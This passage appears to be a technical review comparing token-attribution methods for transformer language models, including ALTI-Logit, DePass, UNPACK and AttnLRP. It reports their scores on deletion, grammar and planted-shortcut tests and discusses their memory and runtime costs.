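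The table shows results for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The "without mixing" variant skips ALTI-Logit's second step, on the assumption that each position still represents only its own token.

| Choice to explain | ALTI-Logit | Without mixing | Gradient length | Deleting each token | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" after a name | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
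| singular or plural noun after "this" or "these" | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| "hated by the teachers" or "by the pie" | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| "also" or "ever" after "even" | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| "drink" or "drinks" after "The grandfathers of Diana" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| "Evelyn" or "Lee" after "Lee gave a grape to" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

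Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their method, ALTI-Logit, aligns with the evidence consistently better than the gradient and deletion methods. It did so on average across their nine sets of short grammar sentences (0.74, against 0.63 for deletion and 0.55 for gradient length), but not on every set, and it did worse than random on the "also" and "ever" sets. Accounting for mixing hardly changed the average, which was 0.73 without it. In individual sets, it helped when another noun came between the subject and the verb, and hurt when the evidence was the word just before the noun.

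ALTI-Logit scored lower on longer agreement sentences from real text, but some of the reference annotations were wrong. Arras and colleagues found that these annotations marked the first subject in the sentence even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With new annotations, ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

Arras and colleagues also adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama 3.2, where it did worse, scoring 0.62 in the 1B model and 0.56 in the 3B model. AttnLRP, a relevance method that also passes credit through the attention weights, scored 0.81 and 0.76. They could not explain why the ranking differs between model families. Part of the reason may be that ALTI-Logit gives a lot of credit to the BOS token in the Llama examples they show. If BOS always ranked first, the score could not exceed 0.5.

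In translation models, measuring effects on the logit overcomes a weakness of vector norms, which do not depend on the output word. Ferrando and colleagues scored each source word by how much its cross-attention vector raised the logit of the reference word. For German-to-English translation, the alignment error rate in the best layer was 26.0 with this method, compared with 41.4 with vector norms.

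### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita treat the model as a graph with two nodes per layer at each position, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. To find information flow routes, they trace a prediction backward through this graph from the final vector, rather than from a word's logit, and keep the connections with high ALTI scores.

ALTI cuts scores off at zero, so none can be negative. The scores compare each vector only with the sum it is part of and don't use the output vector u_w, so they are the same for every possible next word. Suppose the final vector is (2, 1), the sum of (2, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. Information flow routes give A a share of 2/3 and B a share of 1/3, whichever next word is being explained. But if the output vector is (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "London", A contributes everything to the logit of "Paris" and nothing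 to that of "London".

Comparing prompts can partly make up for this. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt, the heads that were active on almost any prompt disappeared. But the result depends on which contrasting prompt is used. In one task, the model completes "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Changing the first year to end in "01" left the relevant heads active, since the answer must still be larger, while changing it to "00" made them less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching, which always needs a contrasting prompt, is fragile.

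*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both information flow routes and path patching. It notes that information flow routes have the advantage of not needing paired prompts, but tend to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching.

The routes also showed something like an attention sink in Llama 2 7B. In many texts, the attention and feed-forward blocks in most layers added almost nothing to the vector at the first period, and that period functioned much like BOS for later tokens. This happened even when the period was part of an abbreviation such as "St."

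### DePass

Like DecompX, DePass first assigns each embedding to its own token, then carries one vector per input token through the model, holding attention weights and normalization scales fixed. After the last layer, the dot product of each token's vector with u_w is that token's signed contribution, and the contributions sum to the logit.

The new element is the rule for feed-forward blocks. Let a_m be token m's part of a neuron's input. DePass gives the token the share

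exp(a_m) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

of the neuron's actual output. With parts of 3 and −2, the shares are 99.3% and 0.7%. If the neuron uses GELU, it outputs 0.84, and the tokens get 0.836 and 0.006. DecompX's slope rule gives them 2.52 and −1.68. DePass thus avoids large contributions that cancel, but a token that pushes a neuron down gets a small share of the output instead of a negative one. Its contribution to a logit can still be negative, because the neuron's output vector may point away from u_w.

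The formula also gives a share of a neuron's output to tokens that contribute nothing to its input, since exp(0) = 1. In long texts, these shares add up. If 500 such tokens accompany the two in the example, together they receive 96% of the neuron's output. The token that activated the neuron receives 3.9%, which is still the largest single share.

The shares also depend on how one groups the tokens. In a prompt about the actress Danielle Darrieux, the three pieces of "Darrieux" have scores of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, which sum to 6.05. When DePass treats the name as one unit from the start, the name's score is 4.12.

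*DePass* justifies the rule by its results. On factual sentences in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, masking the 10% of tokens it ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer by 80.8%, compared with 59.4% for a rule that divides each neuron's output linearly. The exponential rule also did better on sufficiency. However, the formulas describe an ungated block, while the Llama and Qwen models in the tests have gated ones.

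In Llama 2 13B, DePass scored clearly higher on comprehensiveness than gradient and attention methods, both on factual sentences and on choosing between two names. All methods scored close together on sufficiency, with attention slightly ahead. DePass did less well in Llama 3.1 8B, where Jantsch and colleagues used tests that combine both criteria. The table gives the score they also used to test information flow routes, in percentage points, where higher is better.

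| Ranking | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass did worse than average attention on all three datasets and worse than random on movie reviews. This might be partly because credit is diluted in long texts, but nobody has tested that.

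DePass has a practical use that plain attention lacks, because u_w can be any direction of interest. *DePass* describes an experiment in which false statements in the prompt lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on factual questions from 57.5% to 10.2%. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognize untruthful content in the model's internal vectors, then used DePass to find which input tokens had caused the classifier's response. Masking those tokens raised accuracy to 43.1%, while masking the same number of tokens flagged by the classifier itself raised it to 25.7%. DePass did better than the classifier alone in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

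### One prediction, two questions

The following table shows DePass scores for the prompt "The capital of France is". The first two columns of numbers are the scores for the logits of two possible next words, "Paris" and "known". The last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of text | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
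| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| **Sum (logit)** | **17.12** | **12.62** | **4.50** |

"Capital" raises the logit of "Paris" the most, but it also adds 6.00 to the logit of "known". "France" contributes slightly more than "capital" to the difference between the two logits. "The" contributes positively to the logit of "Paris" but negatively to the difference, because it raises the logit of "known" more. Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" would instead address why the model chose this particular capital.

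Logit differences relate more directly to the model's behavior than single logits do, because probabilities depend only on the differences. A gap of 4.50 makes "Paris" about 90 times as likely as "known" (e^4.5 ≈ 90). Adding 100 to every logit would leave every probability unchanged, but a method that explains a single logit would have to assign the extra 100 to something.

GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that explaining them directly inverted AttnLRP's scores. The resulting rankings passed a deletion test on only 6% of sentences. Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary first raised the pass rate to 99%.

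### A linear graph with signed credit

DePass holds attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain how tokens influence those weights. A token can matter because it attracts attention or directs it elsewhere, even if its own value vector adds little. *Every Component Is a Lookup* introduces UNPACK, a method that also credits tokens for their effect on attention.

UNPACK treats both attention heads and feed-forward blocks as weighted sums of vectors. A head weights the value vectors of different positions, and a feed-forward block weights the output vectors of its neurons. UNPACK fixes these weights at the values the model computed, which turns the network into a linear graph through which credit can flow backward.

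1. Each block's output at the last position receives credit equal to its dot product with the target direction. The target is a word's output vector minus the vocabulary average, or the difference between two words' output vectors.
2. A head divides its credit among positions, and a feed-forward block among neurons, according to how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the target. In earlier layers, the direction of the block's own output replaces the target.
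3. The credit then moves to the earlier components that produced these weights and values. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, a third of the credit goes through the queries, a third through the keys and a third through the values.
4. The process repeats until all credit reaches the input embeddings.

Each token's score is the sum of the credit that reaches it, divided by the total positive credit. A negative score means that the token counted against the target.

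Cancellation could make this procedure unstable. If two contributions r are 3 and −2, dividing by their sum gives shares of 3 and −2, and such factors multiply from layer to layer. UNPACK never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values. Here that minimum is 4, so the shares become 0.75 and −0.5. UNPACK then passes on only a quarter of the credit, and the totals no longer match the logit exactly. Some limit is necessary, because without one the rankings on 15 test prompts were no better than chance.

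The second step affects how much credit attention sinks receive. When the researchers divided credit using only attention weights and neuron activations, BOS was the top token on 32% of prompts about two names and 18% of factual prompts. When they also used the vectors and their directions, BOS was never the top token. This is direct evidence that measuring what each token adds, as well as its weight, changes which token appears most important.

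The main test of token scores used 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens. The input embeddings in GPT-2 small were replaced with zeros one at a time, once from the most to the least relevant token and once in the opposite order. The ranking's score is the area between the two curves of the predicted word's probability, and a good ranking gives a large positive area.

| Method | Average area | Sentences with a positive area |
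|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| information flow routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP (AttnLRP with fixed attention weights) | 0.049 | 91% |
| random | −0.001 | 49% |

UNPACK and information flow routes are practically tied, even though the latter ignore the target word and give unsigned scores. Accounting for the target word and for sign gives little advantage on this test, which covers only the model's top prediction and uses only the ranking of the tokens.

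A second experiment shows the benefit of a target-specific score. GPT-2 should complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", and earlier research found heads that detect the repeated name and suppress it. With "Bob" as the target, UNPACK gave the first "Bob" 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second "Bob" position got 23.9% as evidence for itself and 8.7% as evidence for an unrelated name. Repetition thus removed the extra credit that a name normally gets as evidence for itself. Information flow routes gave the control name 7.2% for both targets.

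There is no correct answer to compare these percentages with, but they fit the known mechanism. The first "Bob" also got more credit than the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the second "Bob" had a negative score in three of them.

Backward methods can also score individual heads and neurons, so their results can be checked against interventions. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on the two-name task and compared the results with activation patching. The two methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads, and the linear correlation between their scores was 0.80. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

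A component can get high credit without being specific to the task. In UNPACK's results, first-layer components got high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name.

### Memory and time for long inputs

In a frozen linear network, one can trace contributions in either direction. If F is the matrix that takes a token's embedding to its part of the final vector, then

(F x) · u_w = x · (Fᵀ u_w).

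With the same linear rules, carrying every token's vector forward (the left side) gives the same contributions as carrying one output vector backward (the right side), but the two require very different amounts of computation.

Tracing forward, as in DecompX, requires N² vectors per layer for N tokens. Llama 2 7B has vectors of 4,096 entries, so 1,000 tokens need 4.1 billion numbers per layer, or 8.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. With 4,000 tokens, this grows to 131 gigabytes. DePass can process groups of tokens one after another, which saves memory but takes longer. Tracing backward requires only one vector per position, about 8 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, plus the stored results of the ordinary forward pass.

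Jantsch and colleagues measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B. Peak memory was comparable, but running times were not.

| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 5.0 s | 129 s |
| DePass | 14.9 s | 5,452 s |
| activation patching | 14.9 s | 5,371 s |

On the short factual sentences, DePass took three times as long as the backward method. On the longer inputs, it took 42 times as long and had no advantage over patching.

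ALTI-Logit falls in between. It keeps only one number per pair of tokens from layer to layer (a million for 1,000 tokens), but must still compute a vector for each pair to score it. For UNPACK, the number of scores to prepare grows in proportion to the length of the text and to the square of the number of layers. Listing individual paths through the graph takes much more computation and requires pruning, but the token scores do not depend on this listing.

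The backward approach has drawbacks. It needs another backward pass for each new target word, while DePass can reuse its final vectors to score any word with one more dot product. Jantsch and colleagues' treatment of softmax also assigns about 2.3% of the credit to constants at each layer, and the sum of the token scores differs from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size. Their method can quickly rank the tokens of a long passage, but a table like the one for "Paris", which divides the whole logit among tokens, still requires an exact decomposition and a short prompt.

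## Where the methods and their tests disagree

Researchers have rarely run these methods on the same model with the same test. The table compares the methods and lists the main evidence for each, including tests by people who didn't develop it.

| Method | Components counted | Metric | How layers join | Signed? | Do scores sum to the output? | Models | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
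| Norm-weighted attention | attention | vector length | not joined | no | no | BERT, translation models | word alignment |
| Norms with residual and normalization | attention block | vector length | not joined | no | no | BERT, RoBERTa | stability across retrained copies |
| GlobEnc | all but feed-forward output | vector length | rollout | no | no | BERT, ELECTRA | agreement with gradients, deletion |
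| ALTI, ALTI+ | attention block | distance to output | rollout | no | rescaled to sum to 1 | BERT-type encoders, translation models | deletion, hallucination detection |
| Contribution weights | attention | projection | not joined | yes | yes, within a layer | language models of 7–8 billion parameters | zeroing value vectors |
| DecompX | whole model | share of class logit | vectors carried forward | yes | yes | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | masking, deletion |
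| Value zeroing | whole layer, recomputed | cosine distance | rollout | no | rescaled to sum to 1 | BERT-type encoders, speech models | cue words, probing, blanking |
| Attention knockout | whole model, recomputed | change in probability | later layers rerun | yes | no | GPT-2, GPT-J | is itself an intervention |
| ALTI-Logit | attention; feed-forward terms kept apart | share of word logit | rollout | yes | only with the separate terms | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 | grammatical evidence |
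| Information flow routes | whole model | distance to output | traced backward | no | no | GPT-2, Llama | agreement with patching, deletion |
| DePass | whole model | share of word logit | vectors carried forward | yes | yes | Llama, Qwen | masking |
| UNPACK | whole model | projection onto target | traced backward | yes | approximately | GPT-2, Pythia | zeroing embeddings, known circuits |

Few rows have the same entries in the last two columns, so a claim that one method is more faithful than another often rests on comparing different kinds of evidence. Even when two methods are evaluated on the same model, their ranking can change with the test.

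### The same vectors in different tests

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues tested three versions of norms on their agreement sentences. The table gives rank correlations for pre-trained BERT, then for fine-tuned BERT.

| Norms computed from | Correlation with probing | Correlation with blanking |
|---|---|---|
| attention only | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| attention and residual | −0.35, −0.24 | 0.03, −0.05 |
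| attention, residual and normalization | 0.12, 0.17 | −0.08, −0.17 |

Counting more of the layer made the scores look worse. But the vectors behind the last row did fairly well when Ferrando and colleagues used them, again with rollout, in a deletion test on subject–verb agreement. Scoring the vectors by length gave BERT a comprehensiveness of 0.273, close to the 0.284 for gradient length and far above the 0.108 for attention rollout. Scoring them by Euclidean distance to the output raised this to 0.374. The two groups used different sentences and fine-tuned BERT separately, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the measure scored near random in one test and near a standard gradient method in the other.

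The residual connection explains part of the disagreement. Suppose the cue word adds a vector of length 2 to the masked position and the other words add vectors whose lengths total 2, so the cue has half of the total. If we also count the position's own vector, of length 16, the cue's share drops to 10%, although it is still the most important context word. The probing correlations depend on the size of this share in each layer. A deletion test uses only the order of the tokens, so a large score for the position itself lowers the cue's rank by at most one place. This does not explain the blanking results, which also use ranks. The blanking results probably depend more on the many words with almost no effect, while comprehensiveness mainly reflects the top of the list.

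*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) reports two tests that also rank the methods differently. In one, they replaced the top-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. In the other, they kept only the top 20% of tokens in each review sentence, trained a new classifier on these fragments and measured its performance in percent. Higher is better in every column.

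| Method | Masking, review sentences | Masking, inference between sentences | New classifier, review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 72.4 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 88.3 |
| gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 67.2 |
| integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 64.6 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 92.2 |

Integrated gradients did better than GlobEnc under masking but almost 8 points worse with the new classifier. ALTI did better than both gradient methods on review sentences but worse than both on natural language inference. DecompX came first throughout, so some results hold when the test changes. The new classifier avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it shows whether the selected words contain enough information to predict the label, not whether the original model used them.

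### Frozen attention patterns

DePass and nearly every other method in the table hold the attention weights fixed, so they cannot explain why a head attended to the tokens it did.

The omission matters for induction heads, which copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Suppose a text begins with "Marie Novak", later repeats "Marie", and the model predicts "Novak".

1. In an early layer, a head passes information from each token to the next, so the vector at "Novak" now records that "Marie" came before it.
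2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marie" forms a query that matches keys at positions preceded by "Marie". The key at "Novak" matches.
3. The head attends to "Novak" and copies it to the output.

For example, suppose the head attends to five positions. The key at "Novak" scores 4 and the others score 0, so softmax gives "Novak" a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4) = 0.932. If the transformed value vector at "Novak" adds 10 to the logit at full weight and the other vectors add nothing, the head adds 9.32 to the logit.

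A split based on values credits the 9.32 to the vector at "Novak". The first "Marie" gets credit only for what its trace in that vector adds through the value matrix, which may be close to nothing. Yet replacing the first "Marie" with "Peter" removes the match, so all five weights become 0.2 and the head's contribution falls from 9.32 to 2. Rollout may give the first "Marie" more credit, since it treats part of the vector at "Novak" as belonging to "Marie", but that credit does not come from the match that directed the attention.

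Real models contain such connections. *Every Component Is a Lookup* used UNPACK to trace credit backward from induction heads in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared among the sources of the induction heads' keys in 98% of traces, with a median rank of 3. In the two-name task, the heads that suppress the repeated name appeared in every trace through the queries of the name-copying heads. Both connections match earlier results from path patching. However, UNPACK divides credit equally among queries, keys and values only by convention.

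Holding the attention pattern fixed is reasonable for measuring what a head contributed, given its attention weights. It becomes misleading when a reader takes the scores as a list of the tokens that the prediction depends on.

### AttnLRP and CP-LRP

Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ mainly in whether they freeze attention.

In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues introduced the version now called CP-LRP. They wanted the total credit to stay the same in every layer, and showed that plain gradient×input does not achieve this. At a normalization step with variance V and a small constant ε, only ε / (V + ε) of the credit remains, or about a millionth when V = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. CP-LRP therefore treats the normalization's scale as a constant. It also treats the attention weights as constants, so all credit at a head goes through the values and none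 through the queries or keys.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the constant scale but send credit through the weights as well. When a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the credit. Let z_i be the score that softmax turns into the weight α_i. The score's credit is

R(z_i) = z_i × ( R(α_i) − α_i Σ_j R(α_j) ).

The rule replaces softmax with a linear approximation at the current scores. The approximation's constant term absorbs some of the credit, which Achtibat and colleagues consider appropriate because softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero. The query and the key each get half of the credit that reaches the scores.

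In the "Marie Novak" example, the value and the weight each get 4.66. The score gets 4 × 4.66 × (1 − 0.932) = 1.27, and the key gets 0.64, which the method divides among all the tokens that shaped it. This is an improvement on zero, but replacing the first "Marie" lowered the output by 7.3. With a score of 8 instead of 4, the weight would be 0.999 and the key would get about 0.03, although losing the match would lower the output by nearly 8. Once attention is sharp, a small change in the score barely changes the weight, so a rule based on small changes passes back very little.

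*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection for attention scores that are large but close to one another. Attention then looks flat, and the approximation misses the large effect of removing a token. The paper also objects that the method spreads credit across tokens when attention is flat, even though flat attention can be softmax's default output rather than a response to the input.

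The table compares the two methods. Higher is better in every row, but the scales differ. "Deletion" is the gap between removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first. "Single removals" is the correlation between a method's scores and the effect of removing each token alone.

| Test | Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion, next word on Wikipedia | Llama 2 7B | 7.85 | 10.93 |
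| deletion, full movie reviews | Llama 2 7B | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| deletion, review sentences | BERT | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| deletion, full movie reviews | BERT | 6.75 | 6.36 |
| single removals, review sentences | BERT | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| single removals, full movie reviews | BERT | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| rank of the verb's subject | BERT-base | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| rank of the verb's subject | GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.63 |
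| rank of the verb's subject | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The Llama 2 results come from Achtibat and colleagues, the deletion and single-removal results for BERT from You and colleagues, and the last three rows from Arras and colleagues. On BERT review sentences, AttnLRP is slightly ahead in the deletion test and far behind in the single-removal test. In GPT-2 small, CP-LRP is better at finding the subject, but AttnLRP did better in the 2026 input-flipping test.

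AttnLRP looks like the better choice for Llama models, where it did better in every comparison, though its treatment of attention may not be the whole reason. Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked token lay inside the marked answer to a question. In Flan-T5-XL the accuracies were close (0.94 for AttnLRP and 0.91 for CP-LRP), but in Mixtral they were 0.96 and 0.50. The authors link the gap in Mixtral to its gated feed-forward blocks and to the softmax that routes tokens between them. For BERT, You and colleagues found that skipping the softmax rule helped most in middle and late layers, which suggests a mixture of the two methods might do better than either.

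Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, however they handle softmax, and so fail to conserve total relevance. A head that always attends to the previous token would be an obvious case where this matters.

### Exact sums do not fix one explanation

Different sets of token scores can sum to the same logit, as they do under DecompX's options for handling biases. You et al. show that even a single rule can give different answers. For example, if credit for the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is divided equally at each multiplication, the 4 gets 12 when 2 × 3 is computed first, but 6 when 3 × 4 is computed first.

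| Order of calculation | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row follows from the general form of Achtibat and colleagues' equal-split rule. Every row sums to 24. Setting any one factor to zero removes all 24, so the three factors have equal removal effects, which sum to 72.

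Attention without softmax is a product of three matrices, so either adjacent pair can be multiplied first. You et al. built two small image classifiers that had the same weights and computed the same function, differing only in this order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave both classifiers identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing inputs one at a time. Requiring equal explanations for equal functions therefore does not ensure that the explanations match the effects of removal.

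In a linear network, LRP credit agrees with the effects of removing inputs one at a time. The two can differ in a transformer because every layer multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input. A method can also reach the right total by rescaling. Arras and colleagues object that earlier LRP variants for transformers, including the one Voita and colleagues used for source and prefix shares, fail to preserve the total inside attention and then restore it afterward.

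Deletion tests don't help much in choosing among decompositions whose parts add up exactly. When Modarressi and colleagues left the biases out of DecompX, its parts no longer added up to the logit, but its masking scores fell only slightly. In one of their examples, the tokens kept the same ranking and mainly their signs changed. A test that uses only the ranking cannot show whether a token with a small negative score counted against the prediction.

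### What deletion tests measure

Deleting tokens gives a model unfamiliar text, and replacing them only partly avoids this. Modarressi and colleagues replaced tokens with BERT's mask token because it was used in pre-training, but it may be absent when a classifier is fine-tuned on complete reviews. Other studies replace token embeddings with zeros or block attention to the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on the replacement. To make their measure more robust, they compare removing the highest-ranked tokens first with removing the lowest-ranked first.

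On review sentences, at least, the methods ranked in the same order when Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens as when Modarressi and colleagues masked them. ALTI came first, followed by integrated gradients, gradient×input and GlobEnc.

Natural replacements are another option. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a generative model to rewrite the input so that the predicted label changes. This takes a lot of compute for long texts, and the generator may rely on the same shortcuts as the classifier. The paper tests the approach only on classification.

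When text is redundant, as in the *Solaris* review, the exact effect of removing each token alone is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. In You and colleagues' deletion test on full movie reviews, a ranking based on single removals scored 3.14, compared with 6.75 for CP-LRP. On single sentences, the two were nearly equal (0.78 and 0.79). Neither the effect of removing one token nor that of removing many is obviously the right definition of importance.

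Methods that resemble the test used to evaluate them also have an advantage. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that comprehensiveness and sufficiency favor explanation methods that perturb the input, because the metrics and the methods are both affected by the same unnatural texts. ALTI does not perturb anything, so this bias cannot explain its high scores. The concern applies more to value zeroing's agreement with blanking, and to contribution weights, whose developers tested them by zeroing the same vectors that the weights score.

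Some tests miss differences between methods. Modarressi and colleagues could not remove special tokens, so their test does not measure how much credit a method gives the separator, the token on which norms and attention weights disagree most. *DePass* attributes its close sufficiency scores partly to most methods recovering the key tokens, and suggests that attention scored slightly higher because it preserves the broad meaning of the text. The scale and density of a method's scores can also affect the result, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* warns that these differ between methods. If a test kept every token above a fixed threshold, it would keep more of the text for a method that spreads its scores widely.

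Deletion tests still have some use. Ferrando and colleagues chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency because an earlier comparison had found them better than other faithfulness metrics at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. These tests are more convincing for large gaps, such as DecompX's lead over GlobEnc, than for ranking methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

### Tests with known answers

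If researchers know which tokens a model must use, they can check an explanation without deleting tokens. Grammar tests nearly meet this condition, but researchers know only the grammatical rule, not how the model applies it. A model that predicts "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" may have used "keys" or some other regularity. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) includes the use of human-annotated explanations as the correct answer among its "logic traps".

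How to score the methods is also unsettled. Arras and colleagues measured agreement with the verb's subject in several ways. In GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit ranked the subject higher than CP-LRP did, but CP-LRP gave it a larger share of the positive credit (0.37 against 0.34). They also tried a measure based on the assumption that the subject should get positive credit and every other token none or negative credit. ALTI-Logit got 0.33 on this measure, while random scores got 0.50. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong, so the meaning of the signs remains untested.

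A planted shortcut gives a better-defined answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out the following protocol.

1. Choose a shortcut, such as a special token whose presence determines the label.
2. Insert it into some of the training examples and set their labels accordingly.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixture, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary examples.
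4. Check on new examples that the second model really follows the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens with each explanation method and see whether the shortcut comes out on top.

According to Ferrando and colleagues, gradient length did very well in this test with BERT on review sentences. In their deletion test on such sentences, gradient length had a comprehensiveness of 0.204, compared with 0.317 for ALTI. The planted-token protocol appeared before ALTI, so these results do not show which of the two methods would find a planted token more reliably.

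Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also modified datasets to create known answers. They found deficiencies in saliency maps, rationales and attention, and recommended that new methods pass such a test before deployment. They did not test vector decompositions.

More recent work comes closer to doing so. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) introduces a method for detecting shortcuts in text classifiers. The method selects the attention heads with a large effect on the difference between class logits, then divides each head's effect among the input tokens using the attention weights and the value and output matrices. This division is similar to the projections behind ALTI-Logit and also freezes the attention pattern, although the same study found that shortcuts can change where heads attend. In 2026, UNPACK's developers used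 the two-name task, where earlier interventions had established which heads matter. Those interventions provide a known answer for connections between heads, but not an exact share for each word.

No published study seems to compare GlobEnc, ALTI, DecompX, value zeroing and DePass on one model with a planted shortcut. The papers that introduced ALTI, DecompX and value zeroing use other tests, and in 2025 Arras and colleagues still listed synthetic tasks as future work.

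One could also build the model by hand. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs into working transformers, so every step of the computation is known. Its developers caution that results may not carry over to trained models, because compiled models are simpler and store each variable in its own set of directions. The vectors of different variables therefore cannot cancel in a compiled model, so norms and projections would disagree less than in BERT or Llama.

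The choice of shortcut matters as much as the model. If a single token determines the label, it can act entirely through its value vector, so a method that freezes attention could pass easily. If the label depends on whether a name occurs twice, the model would have to match one token with another, as in "Marie Novak", which would test the part of the computation that freezing attention leaves out.
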